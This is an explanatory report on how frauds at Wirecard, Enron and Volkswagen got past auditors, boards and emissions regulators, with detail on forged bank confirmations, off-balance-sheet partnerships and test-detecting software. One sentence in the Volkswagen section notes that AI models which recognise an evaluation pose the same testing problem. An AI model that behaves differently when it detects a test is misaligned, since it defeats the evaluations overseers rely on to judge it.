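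One result seemed reassuring. Wirecard had moved the processing to its own platform in 2019 and gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December of that year. KPMG's unfinished analysis found no material difference between the records and the accounts, and no serious reason to doubt that the data was authentic. Six years later, the judges in Munich saw no sign that the partner business had existed. If they are right, the records were worthless as evidence, however many there were, because they came from the company under investigation.

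Wirecard replied on May 3 that its revenues had been confirmed to the standard of an annual audit, and that KPMG had merely applied the stricter standard of a forensic investigation. The two standards do differ, as KPMG itself stressed, but checking whether hundreds of millions of euros are in the bank is ordinary audit work. The reply was also circular, because Wirecard was defending its revenues with EY's opinions, which rested partly on the papers KPMG had found insufficient.

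### Two letters from Manila

By the end of 2019, the cash had supposedly moved from Singapore to the Philippines. A new trustee, a lawyer in Manila, claimed to hold €1.9 billion at two large banks there, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. EY was auditing the 2019 accounts while KPMG asked about the same money, and this time EY wanted proof from the banks.

KPMG saw copies of two bank confirmations addressed to EY, dated March 16 and 17, 2020, which named Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries of the funds. KPMG was not satisfied with these copies because it wanted confirmation directly from the neutral department at each bank that handles such requests. It had not managed to obtain this because of the pandemic.

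KPMG was right to insist, because both Philippine banks later disowned the documents and said their own employees appeared to have been involved. BDO blamed a marketing officer, and the Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the papers. A confirmation signed by a real bank employee can therefore still be wrong if that employee is taking part in the fraud or has no access to the records.

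EY kept asking and contacted the banks' head offices. According to press reports, it also demanded that Wirecard transfer part of the money to Germany as a test, but the money never arrived. In mid-June the banks told EY that the documents were fake.

Wirecard had planned to publish its 2019 results on June 18. Instead it announced that EY could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of the group's total assets, and that someone might have deceived the auditor with false confirmations. Its shares fell by more than 60 per cent that day. Braun resigned on June 19, and Marsalek fled the country. The Philippine central bank then said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. On June 22 Wirecard admitted that the cash probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. EY refused to give an opinion on the 2019 accounts.

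### EY's defence

EY said in June 2020 that there were clear signs of an "elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving several parties around the world and meant to deceive investors and auditors. It argued that even extended audit procedures may not uncover a fraud by people who collude. In September 2020, its global chairman, Carmine Di Sibio, wrote to clients that EY regretted not uncovering the fraud sooner.

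The defence is strongest for the spring of 2020, when EY refused to sign even though somebody had set up a false trustee and found help inside two banks. An auditor who had stopped at the two bank letters from March would have had a respectable file of evidence for cash that probably never existed.

The defence is much weaker for 2016 to 2018, when the forged letters could deceive EY only because it accepted a trustee's word instead of asking the bank. If EY had written to OCBC in early 2017, the conspirators would have needed an accomplice inside that bank as well. They might have found one, as they apparently did in Manila, so a direct request would not have guaranteed discovery. But it would have made the fraud harder and riskier, and EY would have had only to send a letter and perhaps have an awkward conversation with the client.

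### The Wambach report and the sanctions

The German parliament's committee of inquiry appointed Martin Wambach, an auditor at Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's work. He delivered his report in April 2021. Parliament kept it secret, but the newspaper *Handelsblatt* published it that November.

Wambach found that EY had missed signs of fraud, had not fully followed professional guidelines and had relied on managers' spoken and written assurances on important questions. According to a later judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court (reprinted by the German chamber of auditors, WPK, 2026), he could not understand how EY had given the 2016 accounts a clean opinion on the basis of the documents he evaluated. He assumed "severe failings" by its auditors. EY has maintained that its staff worked professionally and in good faith.

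Wambach already knew the outcome when he reviewed the files, which made warning signs easier to spot. But his criticism of the reliance on managers' assurances does not depend on hindsight, because under auditing standards such assurances were already no substitute for other evidence.

In April 2023, the audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine, although the firm could keep its existing clients.

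### What Braun denies

Braun has been in custody since July 2020, and his trial in Munich began in December 2022. Prosecutors accuse him and others of inventing billions of euros of revenue. His co-defendants are Wirecard's former chief accountant and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran its Dubai subsidiary. Bellenhaus is the prosecution's chief witness and has confirmed the main points of the indictment. Marsalek is still a fugitive.

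Nobody at the trial disputes that there was a fraud, but they disagree about who committed it. Braun says that he is innocent, that the partner business was real, and that Marsalek's group diverted the profits without his knowledge. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported in November that he still regards himself as Marsalek's victim.

Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called Braun's theory speculation. Födisch said extensive enquiries had found no sign of real partner business or of the embezzlement Braun alleges. He warned the defendants that, if convicted, they could also lose their proceeds from the crime, almost €39 million in Braun's case.

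These remarks came before the verdict, which the court plans to give on January 14, 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Wirecard* (2026). Prosecutors have yet to say what sentences they want, and Braun intends to speak for a whole day first, Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports. The court has not yet decided whether Braun ordered the fraud, tolerated it or knew nothing. The answer matters less for the auditors, because the partners' profits were not in the trust accounts whether they were invented or stolen, and EY could have learned this from the banks.

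### Who can sue EY

Investors have turned to EY because Wirecard has so little left. *Wirecard Newsletter 76* (2025), from the German shareholders' association SdK, put the insolvency estate at about €650 million and the registered claims at €15.4 billion. About 50,000 shareholders had filed €8.5 billion of those claims. The Federal Court of Justice has since ruled that ordinary creditors must be paid before shareholders (Reiter and Kleinmann, 2026, *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate*). The other creditors' claims, about €6.9 billion, are more than ten times the estate, so shareholders can expect nothing from it.

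Investors suing EY have spent years on procedural questions. German law lets a court settle questions common to many investors in one model case, and investors wanted theirs to include the claims against EY. In February 2025 the Bavarian court in charge refused. According to Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026), the court reasoned that the model procedure covered false information to the capital market, and that Wirecard, not EY, had published the accounts and the audit opinions. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling in October 2026.

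The investors' lawyers welcomed that decision, although it sounds like a victory for EY. They now want to resume the individual suits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). In those suits, the investors would have to show that EY breached its duties as an auditor. In February, the same court similarly held that a suit against EY by a bank that had lent to Wirecard should not have been suspended, the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026) reports.

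These rulings settle how people may sue EY but don't decide whether it owes them damages. Heise's *Wirecard scandal* reports that in December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice largely granted a request by Wirecard's insolvency administrator, first made in September 2020, to see EY's files. Those files may provide more evidence.

### Germany's audit reform

Parliament answered the scandal with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, known by its German initials as FISG. Most of it took effect on July 1, 2021. Its main changes were these:

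- Listed companies, banks and insurers must change their audit firm after ten years, without the extensions that the law used to allow.
- The partner in charge of such an audit must hand over after five years instead of seven.
- Auditors may sell these clients fewer other services, which limits their dependence on the client's fees.
- An auditor of a listed company can owe it up to €16 million for ordinary negligence, up from €4 million, and an unlimited sum for gross negligence.
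- Listed companies must have an appropriate and effective system of internal control.
- BaFin can investigate suspicious accounts itself, with powers to question people and search premises.

The last change might have made a difference at Wirecard if BaFin had wanted to use it. Rotation is a less convincing remedy, because EY had audited Wirecard for only about a decade when the company collapsed, and a ten-year limit would probably not have removed EY in time. The duty to have effective controls is also welcome, but FISG did not introduce a separate audit opinion on them like the American one. Making an auditor write to a bank did not require a new law.

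There is little evidence about the reform's effect on fraud. The headline of the 2024 audit market analysis in the chamber's magazine (WPK, 2025) refers to growing momentum, which is roughly what compulsory rotation should produce. But companies can change auditors more often without the new auditors catching more dishonest executives. Wirecard's accounts were false for at least five years before anyone proved it, so a fraud that began under the new rules could easily still be hidden.

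## How did Enron's executives get around controls their board had set?

The most important bypass at Enron, a Houston energy company, began in June 1999, when the directors exempted the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, from a rule against profiting from firms that did business with Enron. The directors saw the danger and added many safeguards over time, but the executives mostly ignored them.

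Most of the detail comes from two investigations in 2002. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined Fastow's partnerships for Enron's own board in *Report of Investigation*. They could not compel anyone to talk, and Fastow and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, largely declined. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations drew on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 directors for *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

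### The 3 per cent rule

Enron needed a lot of money for new projects, but more debt on its balance sheet would have hurt its credit rating. One solution was the special-purpose entity, a company or partnership set up for a narrow task such as owning a power plant. A company normally has to consolidate any entity it controls, which means adding the entity's debts and losses to its own accounts. Under the rules of the time, it could leave out a special-purpose entity if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested at least 3 per cent of its capital and kept that money at risk throughout.

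Suppose an entity buys a power plant for $100 million, with $3 million from an outside investor and $97 million of loans. If the plant is later worth only $98 million, the outsider loses $2 million. Such a small stake gives the outsider little independence, and the SEC's staff regarded 3 per cent as a minimum that might not be enough. But if somebody has privately promised the outsider its $3 million back, the outsider has nothing to lose. An auditor who reads only the entity's founding documents will still see an investor with 3 per cent at risk.

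### Chewco and the $6.6 million

Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had jointly controlled an investment partnership called JEDI since 1993. Because control was joint, Enron kept JEDI's debt out of its own accounts. In 1997 Enron arranged to buy out CalPERS for $383 million and needed a new outside partner to keep the debt out.

Fastow offered to run the buyer, Chewco, himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders and that he would need approval under the company's code of conduct. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, ran Chewco instead. Kopper still needed approval from Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, but Powers and colleagues found no evidence that he obtained it. On a conference call that included Kopper, Fastow told a committee of directors that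 Chewco was not affiliated with Enron.

Enron found no outside investors, so Chewco raised its money as follows:

- $240 million came from Barclays Bank as a loan, which Enron guaranteed.
- $132 million came from JEDI as an advance.
- $11.5 million, or 3 per cent of the total, counted as equity.

Kopper and a friend put in $125,000 of the equity. Barclays also supplied the remaining $11.4 million, under documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron and Chewco called it an investment. This was common practice at the time and might have been acceptable. But Barclays wanted security and got $6.6 million in cash, held in reserve accounts and pledged to the bank. The cash came from JEDI, so Enron's own partnership was protecting Chewco's supposedly independent investor.

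That left at most $4.9 million at risk, about 1.3 per cent of Chewco's capital. Enron should have consolidated Chewco from the start, and JEDI with it. When it did so in November 2001, it added $711 million of debt to its 1997 accounts and took $28 million off that year's profit of $105 million.

Powers and colleagues could not decide whether Enron got the 3 per cent wrong through carelessness or something worse, since it had every reason to get it right. When Enron bought Chewco out in March 2001, Kopper and his friend received more than $10 million for their $125,000 investment.

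### Three waivers for the finance chief

Kopper had no exemption from the code of conduct for his role in Chewco, but Fastow asked for one for LJM1, a partnership he would manage and invest in. The code let Lay approve an employee's stake in a firm trading with Enron if Lay found that it would not harm the company. Lay did so for LJM1 in June 1999 and asked the board to ratify his decision.

The idea of asking the board may have come from Andersen. Benjamin Neuhausen, an accounting expert at the firm, had emailed David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, to ask why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve such a scheme. Duncan agreed that it was a bad idea and replied that he had made the board's approval a condition of Andersen's acceptance, but such a condition protects shareholders only if the board is likely to refuse.

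The directors approved LJM1 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They granted a second waiver in October 1999 for LJM2, a much larger fund, and a third a year later for LJM3, which never started. Some directors later argued that they had "applied" the code rather than waived it, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations pointed out that all three presentations had included an explicit request for a waiver.

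Powers and colleagues accept that LJM2 had a legitimate potential benefit. Fastow knew Enron's assets, so he could buy them faster than a stranger and with lower legal costs, and Enron's business units could always sell to someone who offered more. This gave the exemption a sensible business reason, as Alameda's market making did at FTX. But Fastow also knew how badly each unit needed to sell before the end of a quarter, and some of the people bargaining with him depended on him for their bonuses.

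### The safeguards

The board added controls as the partnerships grew, and by early 2001 it had an extensive set. Richard Causey was Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Buy its chief risk officer, and Jeffrey Skilling its president and, from February 2001, chief executive.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Causey and Buy approve every deal | Causey mainly checked that others had signed, Buy looked mainly at Enron's risk, and some deals never reached them |
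| Skilling approves every deal | He left many approval sheets unsigned, and said he would sign if Causey and Buy had |
| Every deal has an approval sheet | Some had none, some closed before the sheet was complete, and the form came with its boxes already ticked |
| Enron's negotiators do not report to Fastow | In at least 13 deals they did |
| The audit committee reviews the deals each year | It spent half an hour at most on each of two reviews, using incomplete lists |
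| The finance committee reviews the deals each quarter | It held one such review |
| The compensation committee reviews Fastow's income from LJM | It never did |

The last safeguard, a check on Fastow's outside income, might have been the most useful, because an absurdly high figure would have shown that the deals favoured him. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all senior executives, not naming Fastow for fear of starting gossip. He did not get the figures and let the matter drop. Fastow had told directors that LJM took up about three hours of his week. When LeMaistre and another director finally telephoned him in October 2001, after newspapers had taken an interest, he said he had made $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in his notes.

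Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, complained. In his notes for a meeting with Skilling in March 2000, he wrote that he was negotiating against his own boss and felt pressure to accept a deal that was bad for shareholders. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon accepted a transfer, and his successor, Ben Glisan, led the design of LJM2's most damaging deals. That spring, Glisan invested $5,800 in a side partnership with Fastow and Kopper and received about $1 million within two months.

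Better execution would have helped, but the safeguards had a more basic flaw. They were meant to ensure that Enron got a fair price, but Powers and colleagues observe that in many of the LJM deals it is unclear whether Enron was really selling anything. A signatory could have checked the price of such a deal carefully and still missed that there may have been no real sale.

### A Raptor, step by step

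Enron owned shares in young technology and energy companies and had already counted their rising value as profit. If the shares fell, it would have to report losses. The usual protection is a hedge, in which an outside party takes on the risk for a fee. Enron's holdings were too large and too hard to sell for that, so in 2000 it built four entities known as the Raptors. The first worked like this:

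1. Enron set up an entity called Talon. LJM2 invested $30 million in cash, and Enron contributed mainly its own shares and rights to more of them, worth about $537 million at market prices.
2. Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option that would pay off only if Enron's own share price fell. Talon then paid $41 million to LJM2, which now had its money back and an $11 million profit. On paper its original $30 million was still at risk.
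3. Talon promised to pay Enron for any fall in the value of certain investments, and would receive any gains.
4. When one of those investments fell by, say, $100 million, Enron recorded the loss and a matching $100 million gain from Talon's promise. Its reported profit did not change.

Talon could keep its promise only by using the Enron shares that Enron had given it, so Enron's shareholders still bore the loss. If Enron's share price and the investments fell together, Talon could not pay at all.

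Causey signed the hedges for Enron and Fastow signed for Talon. They dated them August 3, 2000, although many were not final until mid-September. On August 3, shares in Avici Systems, one of the companies covered, reached their highest price, $162.50. They had fallen to $95 by the end of September, so the earlier date allowed Enron to offset almost $75 million of losses that had already happened. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why anyone chose that date. An independent counterparty would have objected to covering past losses, but LJM2 already had its $41 million and little reason to object.

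The directors had plenty of clues. The corporate secretary's notes from the finance committee's meeting on the first Raptor include "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility", meaning swings in reported profit and loss. A slide listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk and a review by Causey and Andersen as the remedy. The board approved the deal the next day.

From the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, the Raptors supplied almost $1.1 billion of Enron's $1.5 billion in reported pre-tax profit, not counting the cost of closing them. Enron's shares and its investments lost value at the same time, and by late March 2001 two Raptors were short by $504 million, which Enron would have had to record as a loss. Without telling the board, executives instead put contracts for over $800 million of Enron stock into the structure and recorded a loss of $36.6 million.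 Employees said that Skilling was intensely interested in this fix and personally thanked one of the accountants, but he recalled being only vaguely aware of it.

### Global Galactic

LJM also bought assets that Enron wanted off its books. In the last two quarters of 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to the LJM partnerships, then bought five of them back. LJM made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

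One of the seven was a 13 per cent stake in a company building a power plant at Cuiaba in Brazil, which LJM1 bought for $11.3 million. The sale let Enron stop consolidating the project and report $65 million of income from a related gas contract. The plant then ran into serious technical and environmental problems, and Enron bought the stake back in August 2001 for $14.4 million. One of Fastow's subordinates said Fastow had told her that Enron would take it back if no other buyer appeared. Skilling gave a more innocent reason for the buyback, that Enron's Brazilian staff had misled LJM1 about the project.

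Powers and colleagues found some evidence of unwritten guarantees in three deals but could not establish whether they existed. Fastow later supplied much stronger evidence. He pleaded guilty in 2004 and testified against Lay and Skilling in 2006 about a handwritten list, known as Global Galactic, of promises to protect LJM from losses. He said he had agreed the list with Causey, who had initialled it. Skilling denied knowing of such guarantees. Fastow hoped for a shorter sentence, so his testimony alone would be weak evidence, but the list itself and the pattern of buybacks support it.

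The guarantees would have broken the accounting rules in the same way as Chewco's reserve accounts. If they meant that LJM's money was not at risk, the deals did not qualify as sales. No one could have discovered this from the approval sheets, because the promises were in a private list, not in the deal files.

### The warning to Lay

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, wrote to Lay that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She singled out the Raptors. Lay ordered an investigation, but Enron gave it to Vinson & Elkins, the law firm that had prepared documents for the deals. The lawyers agreed not to question Andersen's accounting advice, and on October 15 they reported that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation.

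The next day Enron announced a $544 million loss from closing the Raptors and disclosed a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity in a call with analysts. It put Fastow on leave on October 24 and filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

### What Andersen was not told

Andersen's best defence concerns Chewco. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had known in 1997 that a large bank supplied the $11.4 million, but had not known about the cash reserves behind it. When Enron showed Andersen the documents in autumn 2001, the firm gave notice of "possible illegal acts". But Andersen's working papers weaken this defence, because they show that the firm knew of the JEDI payment that funded the reserves and had traced the cash in JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute Andersen's account.

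Enron's contract to buy out Chewco described one payment of $5.7 million as "breakage costs", and some evidence suggests that the label was kept vague so that Andersen wouldn't notice the payment. Fastow and Causey would also have had to hide the Global Galactic promises from the auditors, because any one promise could have invalidated the accounting for a sale.

### What Andersen knew and accepted

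Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors, advised on the repairs and charged about $1.3 million for the work. Altogether, Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, on top of its ordinary audit fees, and then audited the resulting accounts.

Andersen put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. In his notes for a February 1999 meeting with the audit committee, Duncan wrote of Enron's accounting practices that Andersen was "on board with all of these, but many push limits". A colleague confirmed through his lawyer that the committee had heard this. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor, did not recall hearing it and said that Andersen usually expressed comfort.

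On February 5, 2001, fourteen Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email summarising the meeting, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM and how much Enron's profits depended on the deals. Someone described part of those profits as "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron because Andersen appeared to have the right people and processes to manage the risk.

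The partners reportedly also planned to suggest that a special committee of directors examine whether the LJM deals were fair. A week later, Duncan and another partner who had attended the meeting met with the audit committee. Duncan reported no material weaknesses and said Andersen would give a clean opinion on Enron's internal controls. There is no evidence that either partner mentioned the previous week's concerns.

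Andersen also overrode its own internal checks. In December 2000 Duncan's team wrote in a memo that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about letting the stronger Raptors cover the weaker ones for 45 days. In October 2001, shortly before the scandal broke, the team amended the memo to say that those partners had considered the arrangement impermissible. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had also objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

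CNN (2002) reported that Andersen rejected the Powers Report as an attempt to protect Enron's leaders and directors by shifting the blame. The criticism is partly fair, because the board had appointed the committee, and one of its members, Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that recommended LJM2. But Powers and Troubh, who judged the board without Winokur, concluded that it had failed in its duties. The directors told the Senate that they had relied on Andersen. The board and Andersen each treated the other as the safeguard, since Andersen's Duncan had wanted the board's approval before accepting LJM, and the board took comfort from Andersen's review.

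### $52 million a year

Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other work. The risk of losing these fees put much more pressure on Duncan and the Houston office, who would have suffered most if Enron had left, than on Andersen as a whole. The $52 million was less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, and a scandal could cost it far more, as the Enron scandal soon did.

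Andersen's advisory role is more damning than the size of its fees, because its accountants could not have objected to the Raptors as auditors without admitting that their own advice had been wrong. The fees don't prove that Andersen gave a favorable opinion in exchange for money, since its accountants may have believed that the structures they advised on technically complied with the rules.

### The conviction and its reversal

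In autumn 2001, as the SEC began asking questions, Andersen's staff destroyed large quantities of Enron documents. In June 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing an official proceeding. It stopped auditing listed companies that August, and economists later used its collapse as a natural experiment.

The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005. The trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, or that it had a particular proceeding in mind when it told staff to follow its policy on discarding documents. The justices did not find Andersen innocent, and the reversal does not vindicate its audits, because the charge had never covered their quality. Prosecutors could have retried the case but chose not to because little of the firm was left.

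### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after the telephone company WorldCom admitted an even larger accounting fraud. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must now personally certify its annual and quarterly reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. At Enron, Fastow would have been one of the two signatories. Like the representation letter that executives sign for their auditors, certification relies on the word of people who may be committing the fraud.

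The Act also required companies to have their internal controls audited, though Congress later exempted many smaller companies. Enron is an awkward example for supporters of this reform, because Andersen was already examining its controls and had promised a clean opinion on them. The law made such opinions common and gave auditors stricter standards for reaching them, but their reliability still depends on an auditor being willing to tell a large client that its controls aren't followed in practice.

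The limits on consulting address what went wrong more directly. Auditors may no longer do internal audits for the companies they audit, as Andersen did for Enron, or design those companies' financial systems. The audit committee must approve most other services in advance. But a company can still ask its auditor how accounting rules apply to a planned deal, and it is not always clear when answering becomes helping to design the deal.

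In a separate change in 2003, American accounting rule-makers replaced the 3 per cent test with one based on who bears most of an entity's expected losses. Talon would probably have failed the new test, since nearly all of its capital came from Enron.

It is hard to tell whether the Act reduced misstatements. Corrections of past accounts by American companies peaked in 2006 and then fell, which could mean that controls had improved or that companies had finished clearing up old errors. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies that had to comply with the rules on controls with those below a size threshold, which could delay. Companies that had to comply reported more cautious profits, but the rules also reduced the market value of small companies. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting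 seemed to have improved since the Act, but that the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak.

The Act's most lasting creation is probably the PCAOB, which ended self-regulation by American auditors of listed companies. It inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the board's members had too much protection from dismissal, but let the board continue. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its duties to the SEC, which already oversees it. The proposal broke the Senate's rules for budget bills, and the PCAOB survived.

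## How did Volkswagen's diesel cars pass emissions tests for years?

Volkswagen's engineers used software that recognised emissions tests, and their diesel cars kept passing in the United States from the 2009 model year until September 2015. The outside check that failed was a regulator's certification test, which the manufacturer partly ran itself, rather than a financial audit. Unlike Enron's executives, who needed an auditor to accept their documents, Volkswagen's engineers had to pass a test that measured exhaust gas with instruments.

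The evidence about who did this is unusually good for employees below the management board. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a 30-page statement of facts, which the company accepted as true and promised not to contradict. Unlike the regulators' complaints about FTX, these are admissions, but they bind only the company. The statement identifies the people involved by letters instead of names. It defines "supervisors" as senior employees below the group's management board, which leaves open what the board knew.

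### A measurement and a promise

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States. California has its own regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), with rules at least as strict. The manufacturer applies to the EPA for each model year and includes the results of its own emissions tests, some of which the EPA repeats. In the main test, the car is driven on rollers through a set pattern of speeds for about half an hour.

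The application must also describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. Many of these are legitimate, but one that weakens the controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet counts as a defeat device. The exceptions are when the official test substantially covers those conditions, when the engine needs protection from damage, and when the engine is only starting up. The EPA does not certify cars with defeat devices.

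Regulators measured exhaust emissions during the test, and for the rest of the car's life they relied on the manufacturer to disclose any device that changed how the emission controls worked. A Volkswagen representative signed a compliance statement with each application. Such a statement protects against a dishonest manufacturer about as much as a management representation letter protects against a dishonest finance chief. Volkswagen's staff also met the regulators and explained the diesel technology in detail, but left out the defeat device.

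### Nitrogen oxides, fuel and filters

Nitrogen oxides form when the nitrogen and oxygen in air react at high temperatures inside an engine. They irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. A petrol car can remove most of them with an ordinary catalyst, which works poorly in a diesel because diesel exhaust contains too much oxygen. Diesel engineers have other methods, but each has drawbacks.

| Method | How it reduces nitrogen oxides | What it costs |
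|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Feeds exhaust back into the cylinders, which cools combustion | More soot, so the filter that catches it fills faster and the engine burns extra fuel to clean it |
| Nitrogen-oxide trap | Stores the gases until a short burst of extra fuel turns them into nitrogen | More fuel, more soot and more wear on the filter |
| Urea injection | Sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, where it helps turn the gases into nitrogen and water | A tank that takes up space and needs refilling |

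In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a 2-litre diesel engine for the American market, where selling diesels was an important strategic goal. The new American limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, about a quarter of what Europe allowed diesel cars from 2009. The supervisors in charge realised that they could not build a car that met this limit and also attracted enough customers.

Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, designed a larger, 3-litre engine that used urea injection. Using enough urea on the road would have required either a bigger tank, which meant a smaller boot, or more frequent refills. Audi's engineers avoided these commercial drawbacks by writing software that injected less urea outside the test.

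### How the car recognised the test

The official speed pattern is public so that every laboratory can run the same test, so Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software should look for. The American city cycle, for instance, begins with a 505-second phase in which the car covers about 3.6 miles. A car that has gone two miles or six in that time is not following the cycle. Computer scientists who later studied the code found that it made this kind of comparison between the distance travelled and the time since the engine started.

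If the driving matched a known test, the car stayed in "dyno mode" (short for dynamometer, the test rollers), with its emissions controls fully working. Otherwise it switched to "street mode", which cut the controls back substantially. Volkswagen admitted that nitrogen-oxide emissions on the road were sometimes 35 times the American standard. The US Department of Justice's press release on the plea, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, put the maximum at 40 times. At that level, a car would emit 2.8 grams per mile, or about 34 kilograms over 12,000 miles, while the standard allowed less than one kilogram.

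The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but every car had the software. Regulators could therefore have picked a car at random from a dealer and repeated the test without detecting the cheating. The same problem arises when testing AI models that can recognise an evaluation.

Volkswagen admitted that about 585,000 cars in the United States, including Audis and Porsches, had defeat devices. In September 2015 it put the worldwide total at about 11 million. Prosecutors in Braunschweig, the German city where most of the criminal cases have been handled, count more than nine million cars, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026).

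### Objections from the engineers

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea from Audi, which called it the "acoustic function" because it had first controlled a fuel-injection setting that made diesels quieter. On May 17, 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it in that form for the American project. A supervisor in the engine development department authorised its use anyway.

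That autumn, lower-level engineers objected again, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of the department. At a meeting in about November 2006, they explained what the software did and what it was for. The head of the department decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

The argument resumed at a meeting on October 5, 2007, under a new head of department, whom the US Department of Justice identified as Jens Hadler when it announced the indictment of six Volkswagen executives and employees. He let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the defeat device. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues three photographs of himself with California's governor, taken at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

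Volkswagen's internal controls worked quite well until the engineers' objections reached someone with the authority to overrule them. The engineers noticed the problem, wrote it down and raised it with the right person, but there is no sign that anyone who objected in 2006 or 2007 told a regulator. Volkswagen could hardly blame a lone programmer, since employees of a Berlin engineering firm it half owned also worked on the software.

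### Repairing the defeat device

In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in dyno mode on ordinary roads, and the hardware could not stand full emissions control for so long.

In July 2012, Volkswagen engineers explained the software to two supervisors in separate meetings. American prosecutors named the supervisors as Heinz-Jakob Neusser, then head of engine development, and Bernd Gottweis, who was responsible for quality and product safety. Both told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software.

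Without the defeat device, the cars would have either failed the test or disappointed customers, so the engineers made the device more accurate instead of removing it. Cars would now start in street mode and switch to dyno mode only when they detected a test. To improve detection, the engineers added a check on the steering wheel, because nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. Some employees again expressed concern and asked their superiors for a decision, and the head of engine development approved the feature in about April 2013.

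Volkswagen put the feature into new cars and, from about 2014, into existing ones through software updates during maintenance. These made the defeat device more effective, but Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the updates would improve the cars.

### Three diesels on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars sold under America's strict emissions limits performed in real driving. It thought they would probably do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It commissioned a team at West Virginia University, which tested three cars in California in 2013: a Volkswagen Jetta with a nitrogen-oxide trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 that both used urea injection.

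The team put a portable emissions analyser in the back of each car and connected it to the exhaust pipe. They drove on motorways, on a hilly rural road and in the traffic of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 2,500 miles. For comparison, they tested the two Volkswagens on rollers at CARB's laboratory.

| Car | On rollers | On the road, as a multiple of the US limit |
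|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Within the limit | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | Within the limit | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the comparison | Generally 1 or less, but higher on the hilly road |

These figures are averages over whole routes. The US Department of Justice and Volkswagen later agreed that the two Volkswagens' emissions peaked at about 40 times the legal limit.

The study tested only three cars, but a random fault was unlikely to explain the two Volkswagens' high emissions on the road, because they had different emissions systems and both were clean in the laboratory. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the analyser or to argue that no diesel could meet the limit on the road. The study could not show that anyone had cheated, and the team did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating.

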